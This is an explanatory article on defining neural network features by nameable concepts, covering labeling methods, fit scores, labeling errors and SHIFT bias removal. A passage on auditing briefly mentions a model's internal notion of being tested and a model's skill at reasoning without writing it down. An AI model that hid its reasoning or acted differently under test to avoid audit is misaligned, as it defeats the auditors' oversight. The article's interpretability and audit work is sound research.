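# Defining a neural network feature as a concept people can name

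## What does it mean to define a feature as a concept people can name?

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output by passing numbers through successive layers of simple arithmetic. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, adjusts the numbers that connect the layers until the outputs are good enough, so developers know how they trained a network without knowing how it works. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain how a trained network works by dividing it into parts and working out what each part does. Researchers call the parts they are looking for "features", but they have not agreed on what makes a part a feature.

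A common definition, called the naming definition, is that a part of a network is a feature, or represents one, if and only if it matches a concept people can name, such as "dog", "curve" or "positive sentiment". It depends on nameability, which is whether something can be described with a short label that a person understands.

### Neurons, directions and latents

The smallest working part of a network is a neuron. It multiplies the numbers it receives by learned weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple function. The output is the neuron's activation, and a layer's activation is the list of these outputs for all its neurons. Some neurons have activations that are easy to describe. For example, *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) cites neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that become active when the image contains a curve.

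A description can also fit a direction, which is a fixed weighted combination of the neurons in a layer, treated as a single quantity. The best-known example comes from word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a result close to the list for "queen", as if one direction represented gender and another royalty.

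Many neurons don't fit any single description. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, give the example of a neuron that is active for pictures of cats and also for pictures of cars. Such a neuron is called polysemantic because it appears to respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than a layer has neurons by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. The overlap does little harm as long as few features are present in any one input. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

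If features do lie along overlapping directions, inspecting neurons one at a time will not find them. Researchers therefore often use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that they train to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned list. Each item on the list is a latent. The rewriting takes two steps:

$$z = g(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

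Here $x$ is the layer's list of activations. The first step computes one number for every latent, and the functions ReLU and $g$ set all but a few of those numbers to zero. The second step multiplies each remaining number by its latent's direction and adds the results and a constant, which gives $\hat{x}$, a copy of $x$. Training rewards accurate copies that use few latents. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, note that the largest SAE in the AI company Anthropic's 2024 study of its model Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million latents, all for activations from the middle of the model.

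Nothing in this training refers to words. It produces a direction for each latent, together with the inputs on which the latent is active, and a labeler (a person or another language model) has to supply a label afterwards. Researchers who use an SAE therefore have to decide whether each of a great many candidates counts as a feature, including those that no label seems to fit.

### Three working definitions from 2022

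Elhage and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, used the word "feature" for the properties of the input that neurons and directions seemed to respond to. Their examples include curves, dog heads, famous people, emotions and the difference between singular and plural. They wanted one term for all of these but found it hard to define, and offered three working definitions.

The first definition counts any function of the input as a feature. They thought this too broad. "Cat" and "car" look like two features, while "cat plus car" looks like a mixture of features, but this definition counts all three as features.

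Under the second definition, the naming definition, features are the presence of human-understandable concepts in the input. Everything that had originally prompted the term fit this definition, but Elhage and colleagues objected to it using the example of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. If AlphaFold's predictions depended heavily on an important chemical structure that no chemist yet understood, the naming definition would still imply that AlphaFold has no feature for that structure.

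Under the third definition, a feature is a property of the input that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to. Elhage and colleagues preferred this definition and wrote the paper with it in mind. But they called it slightly circular, said they were not overly attached to it, and advised against settling on any definition too early.

The AlphaFold case is hypothetical, with no actual structure named. It still shows that the naming definition would give the wrong result if such a case arose. How often such cases arise is an empirical question.

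### The definition in current use

Researchers kept using the naming definition after the objection. In *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) teach newcomers that a feature is a human-interpretable property of the input that the model's activations encode. For example, the word "dog" may have the features "animal", "pet" and "has four legs". Later papers use much the same words. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* (Haque, Turnbull and colleagues, 2025) defines features as "human-interpretable properties that are encoded by model activations". *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines them as "any interpretable properties or characteristics encoded in neurons", and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (Naseem, 2026) defines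 them as "directions in activation space corresponding to interpretable concepts".

These sentences come from surveys and background sections, where authors state what they take to be common ground. They are good evidence of how researchers in the field talk, but weaker evidence that anyone has considered the AlphaFold case and accepted its consequence.

The 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues at first rejects the naming requirement. It defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that can be identified across different contexts, and adds that concepts "need not admit a natural human description". A few paragraphs later, however, it uses "feature" for any representation in a model that corresponds to a human-interpretable concept. Read strictly, this means that a network may hold concepts nobody can describe, but only the describable ones have features. The survey's formal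 definition drops the requirement again. It defines a feature as a geometric structure in the space of activations that predicts the presence of a concept and has a causal bearing on it, with no mention of people. AlphaFold's unknown structure would count as a feature under the formal definition but not under the looser usage. Barez and colleagues remark that most interpretability research deals with concepts humans readily understand, which may explain why the looser usage includes the requirement.

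Other definitions don't refer to people. Bereska and Gavves define features as the units of a network's representations that cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors, and argue that such a definition will hold up better as models move beyond human concepts. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call any subspace of a representation (one direction or several together) a feature, and treat whether it is interpretable as "an empirical question".

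### What the name is a name of

The quoted definitions also differ over what sort of thing a feature is. Rai and Haque and their colleagues define it as a property of the input, while Naseem defines it as a direction inside the network. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) trace this difference to two senses of the word, which they distinguish using terms from the philosophy of mind. The *vehicle* is the internal part that represents something, such as a neuron or a direction. The *content* is what that part represents, such as a curve, the Golden Gate Bridge or positive sentiment.

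Researchers name a feature after the content it appears to represent. When they speak of "the Golden Gate Bridge feature" of a language model, they mean a latent that is active on text about the bridge in San Francisco. The latent itself could be identified by a serial number, and in SAE work it usually has one.

Separating the two senses shows that the naming definition combines the claim that a certain vehicle has a certain content with the claim that people have a word for that content. A unit can fail to meet the definition because its activations follow nothing in particular, or because they follow something definite for which no word exists. In both cases the unit does not count as a feature, although an investigator would want to treat the two cases very differently.

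The first claim is also harder to establish than the ease of labeling suggests. Williams and colleagues point out that philosophers have long disputed what makes a representation about cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. It might be the inputs that activate the representation, the behavior it leads to, or its relations to other representations. Researchers usually label latents based on the inputs that activate them.

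### The definition written out

"Human-interpretable" leaves open how well a unit must match a concept, and on what evidence. The following reconstruction fills those gaps. Let $u$ be a unit, meaning any candidate part of a network that might receive a name: a neuron, a direction or a latent. Then

$$u \text{ is a feature if there is a label } c \in V \text{ such that } s(u, c, D) \ge t.$$

The vocabulary $V$ is the set of labels the labeler may use, including the permitted ways of combining them. The probe dataset $D$ is the set of inputs on which the investigator observes the unit. The fit score $s$ measures how well the label matches or predicts the unit's activations on $D$, and $t$ is the lowest score the investigator will accept.

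The statement covers both routes that *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes, and each route produces a unit, a label and a score. Some researchers divide up the network first and then look for a description of each part, which means holding $u$ fixed and searching through $V$. Others start with a list of human concepts and look for parts that match, which means holding $c$ fixed and searching through the units.

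Haque and colleagues' work on p-IgGen, a small language model trained on antibody amino-acid sequences, illustrates each of these terms. Their units were the latents of SAEs. Their vocabulary was a short list of facts that immunologists already record: whether an amino acid lies in one of the six regions that largely determine what an antibody binds to, and which inherited gene segments the sequence derives from. The probe dataset was the validation portion of a collection of 149,069 sequences. They scaled each latent's activations to between 0 and 1, counted the latent as "on" above a cut-off, and compared when it was on with when the concept was present.

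Haque and colleagues measured fit with $F_1$, which combines how often the concept is present when the latent is on with how often the latent is on when the concept is present. It reaches 1 only if both proportions are 1. A latent that was always on would score $2\pi/(1+\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the share of the dataset in which the concept is present. They therefore called a latent a feature if its score exceeded that value by more than 0.2 at any of five cut-offs.

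Such choices matter a lot, because the score a latent needs rises with how common the concept is. For a concept present in a tenth of the data, the always-on score is 0.18 and a latent needs more than 0.38. For a concept present in half the data, it needs more than 0.87. Once a concept is present in two thirds of the data, the always-on score reaches 0.8 and the threshold reaches 1, so no latent can pass, however closely it follows the concept. Haque and colleagues call the threshold "somewhat arbitrary" and expect latents just below it to correlate meaningfully with the concept too.

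The investigator chooses all four terms. If the others stay fixed, adding labels to $V$ can only increase the number of units that count as features, and raising $t$ can only reduce it. Changing $D$ can do either. For example, the neuron that is active for cats and for cars may match the label "cat" perfectly on a dataset of animal photographs, and so count as a feature. If street scenes are added to the dataset, the label no longer fits, even though the network has not changed.

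The choice of $s$ determines which kinds of mismatch matter. $F_1$ depends only on whether a latent is on or off, whereas a correlation also depends on how strongly it is on. Neither requires intervening on the network. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, sets a stricter test for whether part of a model represents a concept: the part must be active when the concept is present, and removing or altering it must change the role the concept plays in the model's predictions. Ronge and colleagues adopt a version of this test for SAE latents.

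The second condition can change which features are identified. Haque and colleagues found that turning up a latent that correlated highly with a concept did not always push the model's output toward that concept. Including such interventions in the fit score would have produced a different set of features from the same model.

### Strong and weak versions

The reconstruction uses "if". Whether to add "only if" is a separate decision, which the short definitions in the literature seldom make explicit.

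If nameability is *necessary*, a unit without a fitting label is not a feature. The AlphaFold objection applies only to this claim, so someone can accept it in full and still hold that every unit with a good label is a feature.

Units that match a label well but play no part in what the network does are counterexamples to the other claim, that nameability is *sufficient*. The antibody latents that matched a concept but did not steer the model may be examples, but a latent can matter to a network without being a good way to control it. Joshi and colleagues raise a more basic worry, that machine-written labels can score highly even on random structure.

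Nameability may also be only evidence that a unit is a feature. On this view, a good label makes it more likely that the unit is a feature, and the lack of one makes it less likely, but something else makes it a feature. Anyone who holds this view needs a separate account of what that is, such as the irreducible units of Bereska and Gavves. Similarly, in the passage from Elhage and colleagues, properties that people could understand led them to the idea of a feature, but they then defined it with a statement about large networks.

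The strong version of the naming definition makes nameability both necessary and sufficient for being a feature. The weak version treats nameability as evidence. Haque and colleagues' working rule is strong, perhaps unintentionally. They first write that a latent is an "interpretable feature" *only if* it passes the test, and shortly afterwards that they labeled a latent a "feature" *if* it passed. The second statement drops the word "interpretable", which leaves no room for a feature that is not interpretable.

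A second distinction, independent of the first, is between concepts that already have a name and concepts that could be given one. Freiesleben counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. This standard is easy to meet, since one chemist using a word that a colleague understands would be enough. Which concepts meet it also changes over time. "Smartphone" was not a human concept a hundred years ago, and people 100,000 years ago probably had rich concepts about hunting that nobody now understands.

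If $V$ contains only the words in use today, the number of features in a network can rise when somebody coins a term, even though its weights don't change. A fixed list like the one in the antibody study is even narrower, because specialists can name concepts that the investigators did not include.

If $V$ includes every label that people could learn to use, this oddity disappears and the AlphaFold objection becomes much weaker. Elhage and colleagues wrote that we might not "initially" understand the structure, which leaves open that chemists would come to understand it, and on this wider reading it would then have been a feature all along. An investigator could still show that a unit is a feature by producing a label that fits, but could not show that a unit is not a feature, because a unit that matches no current label may match one that does not exist yet.

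## How does a unit get its name, and how is the fit measured?

Researchers have largely automated proposing labels and scoring their fit. The procedures differ in where the label comes from and how they test it, so a unit can pass one test and fail another. A unit *fires* on an input when its activation exceeds a chosen level, usually zero for an SAE latent.

### Choosing from a fixed list of concepts

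In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) labeled units in image classifiers with concepts from a list drawn up in advance. To do this, they merged several collections of annotated images into one dataset, Broden. Its annotations mark the pixels that belong to each object, object part, material and color, while textures and scenes have labels for the whole image. Every concept on the list corresponds to an English word and has at least ten example images.

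The units in this study compute a separate activation for each region of an image. The procedure tests one unit against one concept in four steps:

1. Run every image in Broden through the network and record the unit's activation in every region.
2. Find the level that the unit exceeds in only 0.5 percent of all regions. The unit counts as firing above that level.
3. Enlarge the map of activations to the size of the image and mark the pixels where the unit fires.
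4. Count the pixels where the unit fires and the concept is present, and divide by the number of pixels where at least one of these is true.

The result is the intersection over union, or IoU:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(u,c)=\frac{\sum_x |M_u(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_u(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

Here $M_u(x)$ is the set of pixels in image $x$ where unit $u$ fires, and $L_c(x)$ is the set of pixels annotated as concept $c$. The score is 0 if the two sets never overlap and 1 if they always coincide. Bau and colleagues compared each unit with 1,197 concepts, called it a detector for a concept if the score was above 0.04, and kept the highest-scoring label if several passed.

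The second step of the procedure keeps scores down, so a cut-off of 0.04 is less lenient than it looks. If a unit fires on 0.5 percent of all pixels and a concept covers 5 percent, the unit can score at most 0.1, even if it never fires outside the concept. Bau and colleagues used the cut-off to compare whole networks rather than to certify individual labels. They found that other cut-offs changed the number of detectors in each network but not how the networks ranked.

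To check individual labels, Bau and colleagues showed human raters 15 images with the most strongly activating patches highlighted and asked whether a phrase described most of the patches. The units came from a version of AlexNet, an early image classifier, trained to recognize places. Among units that people could interpret, raters accepted 71 percent of the automatic labels in the last of the five layers tested and 37 percent in the first. For labels written by people, the figures were 91 and 82 percent. Bau and colleagues attributed the poor result in the first layer to their list of labels, which had too few words for simple colors and textures.

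### Writing a label and predicting activations from it

A language model can write labels instead of choosing them from a fixed list. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a neuron has a separate activation for each token.

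The method has three steps. In the first, GPT-4 receives passages on which the neuron fires, together with the activations, and writes a short label. In the second, called simulation, GPT-4 receives the label and a set of passages without the activations, and predicts how strongly the neuron fires on each token. The third step compares the predictions $\hat a_i$ with the true activations $a_i$ by calculating their correlation:

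$$r=\frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(\hat a_i-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i(\hat a_i-\bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

A bar over a symbol means the average. The score is 1 if the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the activations, and close to 0 if the two are unrelated.

Bills and colleagues labeled all 307,200 neurons. OpenAI reported that over 1,000 labels scored at least 0.8, which it took to mean that the label accounted for most of the neuron's strongest activations. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) put the number at about 1,700. On either count, fewer than 1 percent of the labels scored that high, and the vast majority scored poorly.

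Some of the low scores were due to the labeler, since people wrote better labels than GPT-4 did and more capable labelers got higher average scores. OpenAI also suggested that some neurons might be polysemantic and that others might represent a single concept that people don't understand or have no word for. A low score doesn't distinguish between these causes, so a neuron with a nameable concept could fail the naming definition only because the labeler didn't find the right label.

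### Asking a judge to pick out the passages

Simulation takes a lot of compute because the model has to predict an activation for every token. It also gives a lot of weight to how strongly a unit fires, which matters less for SAE latents because they are inactive on nearly all text. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) therefore proposed treating a label as a yes-or-no test of whether a latent fires on a passage.

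The researchers recorded the latents' activations on a sample of 10 million tokens. For each latent, they gave a language model 40 passages of 32 tokens, with the firing tokens emphasized, and the model wrote a label. In the test they call detection, a second model receives the label and a mixture of firing and non-firing passages, and has to pick out the ones on which the latent fires. They estimated that writing labels this way would cost about $200 per million latents.

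Detection is easier for the judge than simulation because the judge doesn't have to locate the token on which the latent fires. In a related test called fuzzing, the judge sees passages with certain tokens marked and decides whether the marks are in the right places. A label that names the right tokens but leaves out the context they must appear in can score well on fuzzing but worse on detection. Paulo and colleagues recommend using both tests.

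### One unit and several verdicts

Suppose an investigator runs 10,000 passages through a language model, and a unit labeled "coffee" fires on 200 of them. Of the 150 passages that are about coffee, the unit fires on 120. It therefore also fires on 80 passages that are not about coffee and stays inactive on 30 that are.

$F_1$ combines the unit's precision and its recall. Precision here is the share of passages the unit fires on that are about coffee, and recall is the share of coffee passages it fires on. The correlation in the table uses only whether the unit fires, not how strongly.

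| Fit score | Calculation | Value | Cut-off | Is the unit a feature? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 120 / 200 | 0.60 | 0.80 | No |
| Recall | 120 / 150 | 0.80 | 0.80 | Yes |
| IoU | 120 / (200 + 150 − 120) | 0.52 | 0.04 | Yes |
| $F_1$ | 2 × 120 / (200 + 150) | 0.69 | 0.23 | Yes |
| Correlation | from the four counts | 0.69 | 0.80 | No |

The precision and recall cut-offs are only illustrations. The IoU cut-off comes from Network Dissection, although Bau and colleagues applied it to pixels. Haque and colleagues' rule for antibody latents gives the $F_1$ cut-off for a concept this rare. The correlation cut-off is the level at which OpenAI considered a neuron well explained.

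The activations and the label are the same in every row, yet the unit counts as a feature in three rows and not in the other two. Changing the cut-off can also change the result. The unit would pass with an IoU cut-off of 0.5 but fail at 0.55. At 0.04, an overlap of only 14 passages would be enough, even though the other 186 of the 200 firing passages would have nothing to do with coffee. Chance alone would produce an overlap of about 3, so a unit that barely passes has some connection with the concept, but "coffee" would be a poor description of it.

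Plain accuracy, the share of passages that the label classifies correctly, is much less useful here. The label "coffee" is 98.9 percent accurate, but a label that applied to no passages would still be 98 percent accurate, because the unit is inactive on 9,800 of the 10,000 passages.

A detection test can avoid this problem by using equal numbers of firing and non-firing passages. A judge who applied the label perfectly would accept 60 percent of the firing passages and wrongly accept about 0.3 percent of the others, for an accuracy of about 80 percent. But an equal split also makes non-firing coffee passages rarer relative to firing ones than they are in ordinary text, so the test is unlikely to reveal that the unit stays inactive on a fifth of all coffee passages.

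### Why labels come out too narrow or too broad

Labelers usually name a unit by looking at the inputs that make it fire most strongly. These inputs are easy to find and tend to have something obvious in common, but they are a small and unusual sample of everything that makes the unit fire.

A label written from a unit's strongest examples is too narrow if those examples share a detail that the weaker ones lack. A unit might fire on any mention of coffee but most strongly on espresso, and a labeler who saw only the top 20 passages would reasonably write "espresso". Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from the top examples were often concise and accurate for those examples but failed to cover the rest of the unit's activations. Drawing examples from every level of activation helped, but sometimes made the labels too broad to be informative.

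A label can also be too broad when the labeler sees only the top examples, because passages on which the unit fires cannot rule out a wider concept. If every example mentions coffee, every example also mentions a drink. The labeler can reject "drinks" only after seeing a passage about another drink, such as tea, on which the unit stays inactive.

Some tests give a perfect score to a label that is too broad or too narrow. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, give the example of a neuron that fires only on pets, tested on six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A rater who looked only at the three pictures that make the neuron fire would give "animal" the same perfect score as "pet", because all three show animals. A rater who looked only at pictures that match the label, and checked whether the neuron fires on them, would give "dog" a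 perfect score too. The correct label scores highest on IoU, with 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal".

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this example into two checks on the fit scores. They took a correct label and either removed half of the inputs it applied to, as if the label were too narrow, or added inputs it did not apply to, as if it were too broad. A reliable score should fall in both cases. Only five of the 18 scores they tried passed both checks, including IoU, $F_1$ and correlation. But correlation failed when the test inputs were a mixture of the strongest examples and random text, which is how Bills and colleagues calculated it. Showing raters only the strongest examples, as Bau and colleagues did in their human check, also failed.

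### Errors in confident labels

Huang and colleagues measured how much this matters by testing a random sample of 300 labels for GPT-2 XL neurons, drawn from labels that had scored at least 0.8. For each label, they asked GPT-3.5 for 20 words or phrases that the label covered, put each one in a sentence and checked whether the neuron fired. They also searched a large body of text for passages that made the neuron fire and used GPT-3.5 to decide whether the label covered them.

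On average, a neuron fired on 64 percent of the inputs its label covered, and the label covered only 50 percent of the inputs on which the neuron fired. Huang and colleagues call the first figure precision and the second recall. The terms are swapped in the coffee example because it treats the neuron as a detector of the concept, whereas they treat the label as a prediction about the neuron. $F_1$ is the same either way, and it averaged 0.56. It was 0 when they paired the labels with random neurons, so the labels did contain information about their neurons. But the labels were wrong far more often than a score above 0.8 suggests. For example, the neuron labeled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it also fired in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence.

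The high scores were possible because Bills and colleagues calculated each one from just ten passages: five on which the neuron fired most strongly and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" but has the label "the years 2000 and 2001". The label is wrong about half of what it covers, but the test can reveal the error only if one of the five random passages contains "2001". If one passage in a thousand contains it, the chance is $1-(1-0.001)^5$, or about 0.5 percent, so the label can get a perfect score the other 99.5 percent of the time.

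Ambiguous wording in some labels also caused trouble. More than 30 percent contained the phrase "related to", and others were phrased like "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". An investigator who takes the latter label to include question marks will calculate a different score from one who doesn't, even with the same neuron and passages.

### Coffee and coffins

More recent labels for SAE latents contain similar errors. Ronge and colleagues examined latents from Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B, with labels written by OpenAI's o4-mini. One latent in layer 29 had the label "references to coffee", but it fired on the token "coff", which occurs in both "coffee" and "coffin".

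They confirmed this by intervening on the model. They gave it the start of a sentence in which five people at a funeral lower something, and the unaltered model continued with "coffin". When they turned the latent down strongly, the model used other words instead, such as "casket". A latent for coffee should have had no effect on this sentence. The model could still write about coffins, so the latent affected the piece of spelling rather than the object. A latent labeled "Morocco" likewise fired on "mor" in words such as "morsel" and "morals".

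The label "coffee" was probably a good summary of the passages the labeler saw, since ordinary text mentions coffee much more often than coffins. For the same reason, a fit score may not reveal the mistake. If the scored passages include almost no coffins, the label "coffee" loses hardly any points. The score also counts errors without sorting them by kind. In the worked example, the unit fires on 80 passages that are not about coffee. If all 80 were about funerals, an investigator who read them could replace the label with "words containing *coff*" and get a near-perfect match.

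Latents with similar labels did not always behave similarly either. Three latents in different layers had the same label, "references to coffee", but fired on different parts of the same text and changed the model's output in different ways. Another, labeled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee", fired on "cup of poison" but not on the word "coffee" alone. A latent that was supposed to track discussions of climate change fired on more than 96 percent of all tokens.

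Ronge and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so they don't show how common such errors are. They also found labels that held up well. A latent in layer 18, labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms", fired on coffee vocabulary in English, German and Japanese, and turning it up changed the drink the model named as its favorite from a margarita to coffee. The "coff" latent also had a plausible label about coffee, and it took additional tests to tell which label was accurate.

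### The standard of testing in late 2026

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), at the interpretability company Goodfire, ran a more demanding set of tests in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They used AI agents to label neurons in the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The agents ran experiments on a neuron before describing it, instead of writing a label from a fixed set of examples. The researchers then tested the labels in three ways, each with a different standard of comparison.

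In the first test, detection, a judge model used a label to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was 95 percent accurate when the non-firing passages were random text. If half the passages were firing ones and the judge rejected all the random text, it would have to recognize 90 percent of the firing passages to reach that accuracy. For the coffee unit, it would recognize only 60 percent. But random text is easy to reject because very little of it resembles any particular label. A judge with the label "coffee" could do well even if the neuron also fired on coffins. Passages chosen because they nearly match the label would be a harder test.

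Tigges and colleagues used simulation to measure how useful a label's predictions were to the network itself. Removing a neuron, called ablation, makes the model perform worse. A simulator predicted the neuron's activation on each token from the label, and the researchers measured how much of the damage those predictions could repair. In the range where the neuron fires strongly, the predictions repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage. Unlike a correlation, this measure gives the most weight to the errors that hurt the model most. However, it leaves out weak activations. They defend this omission by showing that removing the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in each run increased the model's average prediction error by only 2.9 percent.

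In the last test, a model used the label to write new text meant to make the neuron fire. The new text produced a higher activation than any found in a collection of 10 billion tokens. A label that merely summarized existing examples would be unlikely to achieve this, so the result is good evidence that the labels identify something that drives the neurons. It is weaker evidence that a label has the right breadth. Given the label "the years 2000 and 2001", a writer could make the earlier neuron fire strongly by mentioning 2000, and the mistake about 2001 would not affect the maximum.

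These results are far better than those of 2023, when most labels for GPT-2 XL scored poorly and even the best were often wrong. But the two sets of results come from different models and different tests, so their numbers cannot be compared directly.

### When a unit fires and what it does

A label can describe when a unit fires without describing how the unit affects the network's output. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on periods. The neuron might make the model capitalize the next word, or it might help the model count sentences. The label "periods" would predict the neuron's activations perfectly in either case.

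In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) tried to establish two claims about each latent they studied closely in Claude 3 Sonnet. The first was that the concept the latent is named after is reliably present when the latent is active. They tested this by asking another model to rate passages from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). The second claim was that changing the latent's activation changes Sonnet's behavior in a relevant way.

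Huang and colleagues found that labels were little help in identifying which neurons in GPT-2 XL affected its answers. One of their tests used prompts such as "The year after 2023 is", which the model completes correctly. They replaced the activations of selected neurons with those from a prompt about the year 2000. If the neurons carry the year, the answer should change from 2024 to 2001. They tried the same kind of swap with numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations. Except with numbers, neurons chosen by their labels generally had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random. Neurons chosen because their activations closely followed the relevant words had a much larger effect, so the layer did contain neurons that mattered for these tasks.

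Conversely, a unit's effect can be easy to name while the inputs that activate it are hard to describe. Paulo and colleagues found a latent in Google's Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words associated with reputation. It activates in many contexts where such a word is likely to come next, and these contexts have no other simple description. Its detection score was only 0.6.

To score labels for effects, they generated text with and without an intervention on the latent, and asked whether the altered text makes the label easier to guess:

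$$S=\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z\mid \text{altered text})\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z\mid \text{ordinary text})\big]$$

Here $z$ is the label and $p$ is the probability that a scoring model gives it after reading the text. A strong enough intervention could make a model repeat one word endlessly, which would be trivial to describe, so the comparison includes only interventions that change the model's predictions by the same amount.

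*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds the word "John" to the output, both when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. An existing automated label for when the neuron fires doesn't mention John. Computer security and the Bible would seem unrelated to an investigator who looked only at the inputs, but the neuron adds the same name to the output in both cases.

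The naming definition does not specify which of these labels has to fit. The reputation latent is a doubtful feature if its label must predict when it fires, but a clear one if the label must predict its effect. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) compares labels based on a unit's inputs with labels based on its outputs and finds that combining the two works best for describing both what activates the unit and what effects it has.

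## Why do people who audit models want features with names?

People who audit an AI model investigate whether it has dangerous or unwanted tendencies, usually before its developer releases it. They can learn a lot by giving the model tasks and reading what it writes, but this works less well if the model does much of its reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey gives this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to decompose models completely toward methods that help with present-day safety work.

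Auditors ask questions in words, such as "Does the model represent that someone is testing it?" The model's activations are numbers, so auditors need a way to connect them to those words, and a labeled feature provides one.

Labels are especially useful because there are too many units to inspect one by one. Templeton and colleagues found that about 65 percent of the 34 million latents in Anthropic's largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. That leaves about 12 million, and an auditor who spent ten seconds on each would need almost four years without a break. Searching the labels for "test" or "exam" takes seconds. The auditor can also start from a suspicious passage and read the labels of the latents that fire on it. On average, fewer than 300 fire per token.

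Labels also help auditors compare a model before and after training. Suppose latent 9,493,533 fires twice as often after a round of training. If it is labeled "brain sciences", the auditor has something to investigate and can explain the finding to a manager or regulator who knows nothing about SAEs. Without a label, the auditor would learn almost nothing from the change. Auditors can also use labels to choose which latents to switch off, then see how the model's behavior changes.

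These uses require reasonably accurate labels, but they don't require the naming definition to be true. An auditor can prefer units with names and still accept that a unit without one is a feature.

### Removing a bias by hand

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people could repair a biased classifier by inspecting its parts. The classifier labeled short professional biographies as those of professors or nurses. All the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women, so it could get every answer right by detecting gender. The researchers then tested it on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses, so gender did not predict profession.

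The classifier used activations from Pythia-70M, a small language model for which the researchers had trained SAEs. Their repair method, called SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Find the latents that most affect the classifier's answers on the biased training data.
2. Inspect each one and judge whether it is relevant to the person's profession.
3. Switch off the irrelevant ones by setting their activations to zero.
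4. If necessary, train the classifier further on the same biased data to recover any accuracy lost in the third step.

The first step estimates how much worse an answer would get without a given latent:

$$\mathrm{IE}(a)=m(x\mid a=0)-m(x), \qquad m(x)=-\log C(y\mid x)$$

Here $a$ is the latent's activation, $x$ is a biography, and $C(y\mid x)$ is the probability the classifier assigns to the correct profession $y$. A large positive value means the classifier relies on the latent. Running the model again for every latent would be slow, so Marks and Rager's team estimated the values from gradients, which measure how quickly $m$ changes as an activation changes. This left 67 latents to inspect.

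The researchers inspected these latents themselves, without ready-made labels, by looking at the passages where each latent fired most strongly and the words whose probabilities changed most when they switched it off. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant, including some that promote female-associated language in biographies of women.

The table gives each classifier's accuracy on the balanced set, in percent. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answers matched the person's gender instead of the profession, so 50 is ideal. The last column gives the classifier's lowest accuracy among the four groups.

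| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 latents removed using gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons removed using gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Switching off the 55 latents removed nearly all of the classifier's dependence on gender. After further training, the classifier was as accurate overall as one trained on balanced data, although its own training data included no labeled male nurses or female professors. Selecting latents by the researchers' judgment worked as well overall as selecting them automatically using the gender labels, and better for the group with the lowest accuracy.

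Marks and colleagues could not do the same with neurons. Essentially none of the neurons made sense to them, so they had no basis for deciding which to remove. Even an automatic selection of neurons that used the balanced data did much worse than SHIFT.

The experiment is good evidence that understandable units are useful, but it did not require accurate labels. Someone who mislabeled a latent "women's first names" when it fired on "she" would still have switched it off. The people inspecting the latents had also designed the test, so they knew gender was the unwanted signal. SHIFT doesn't require this knowledge, but the experiment doesn't show how well SHIFT would work without it.

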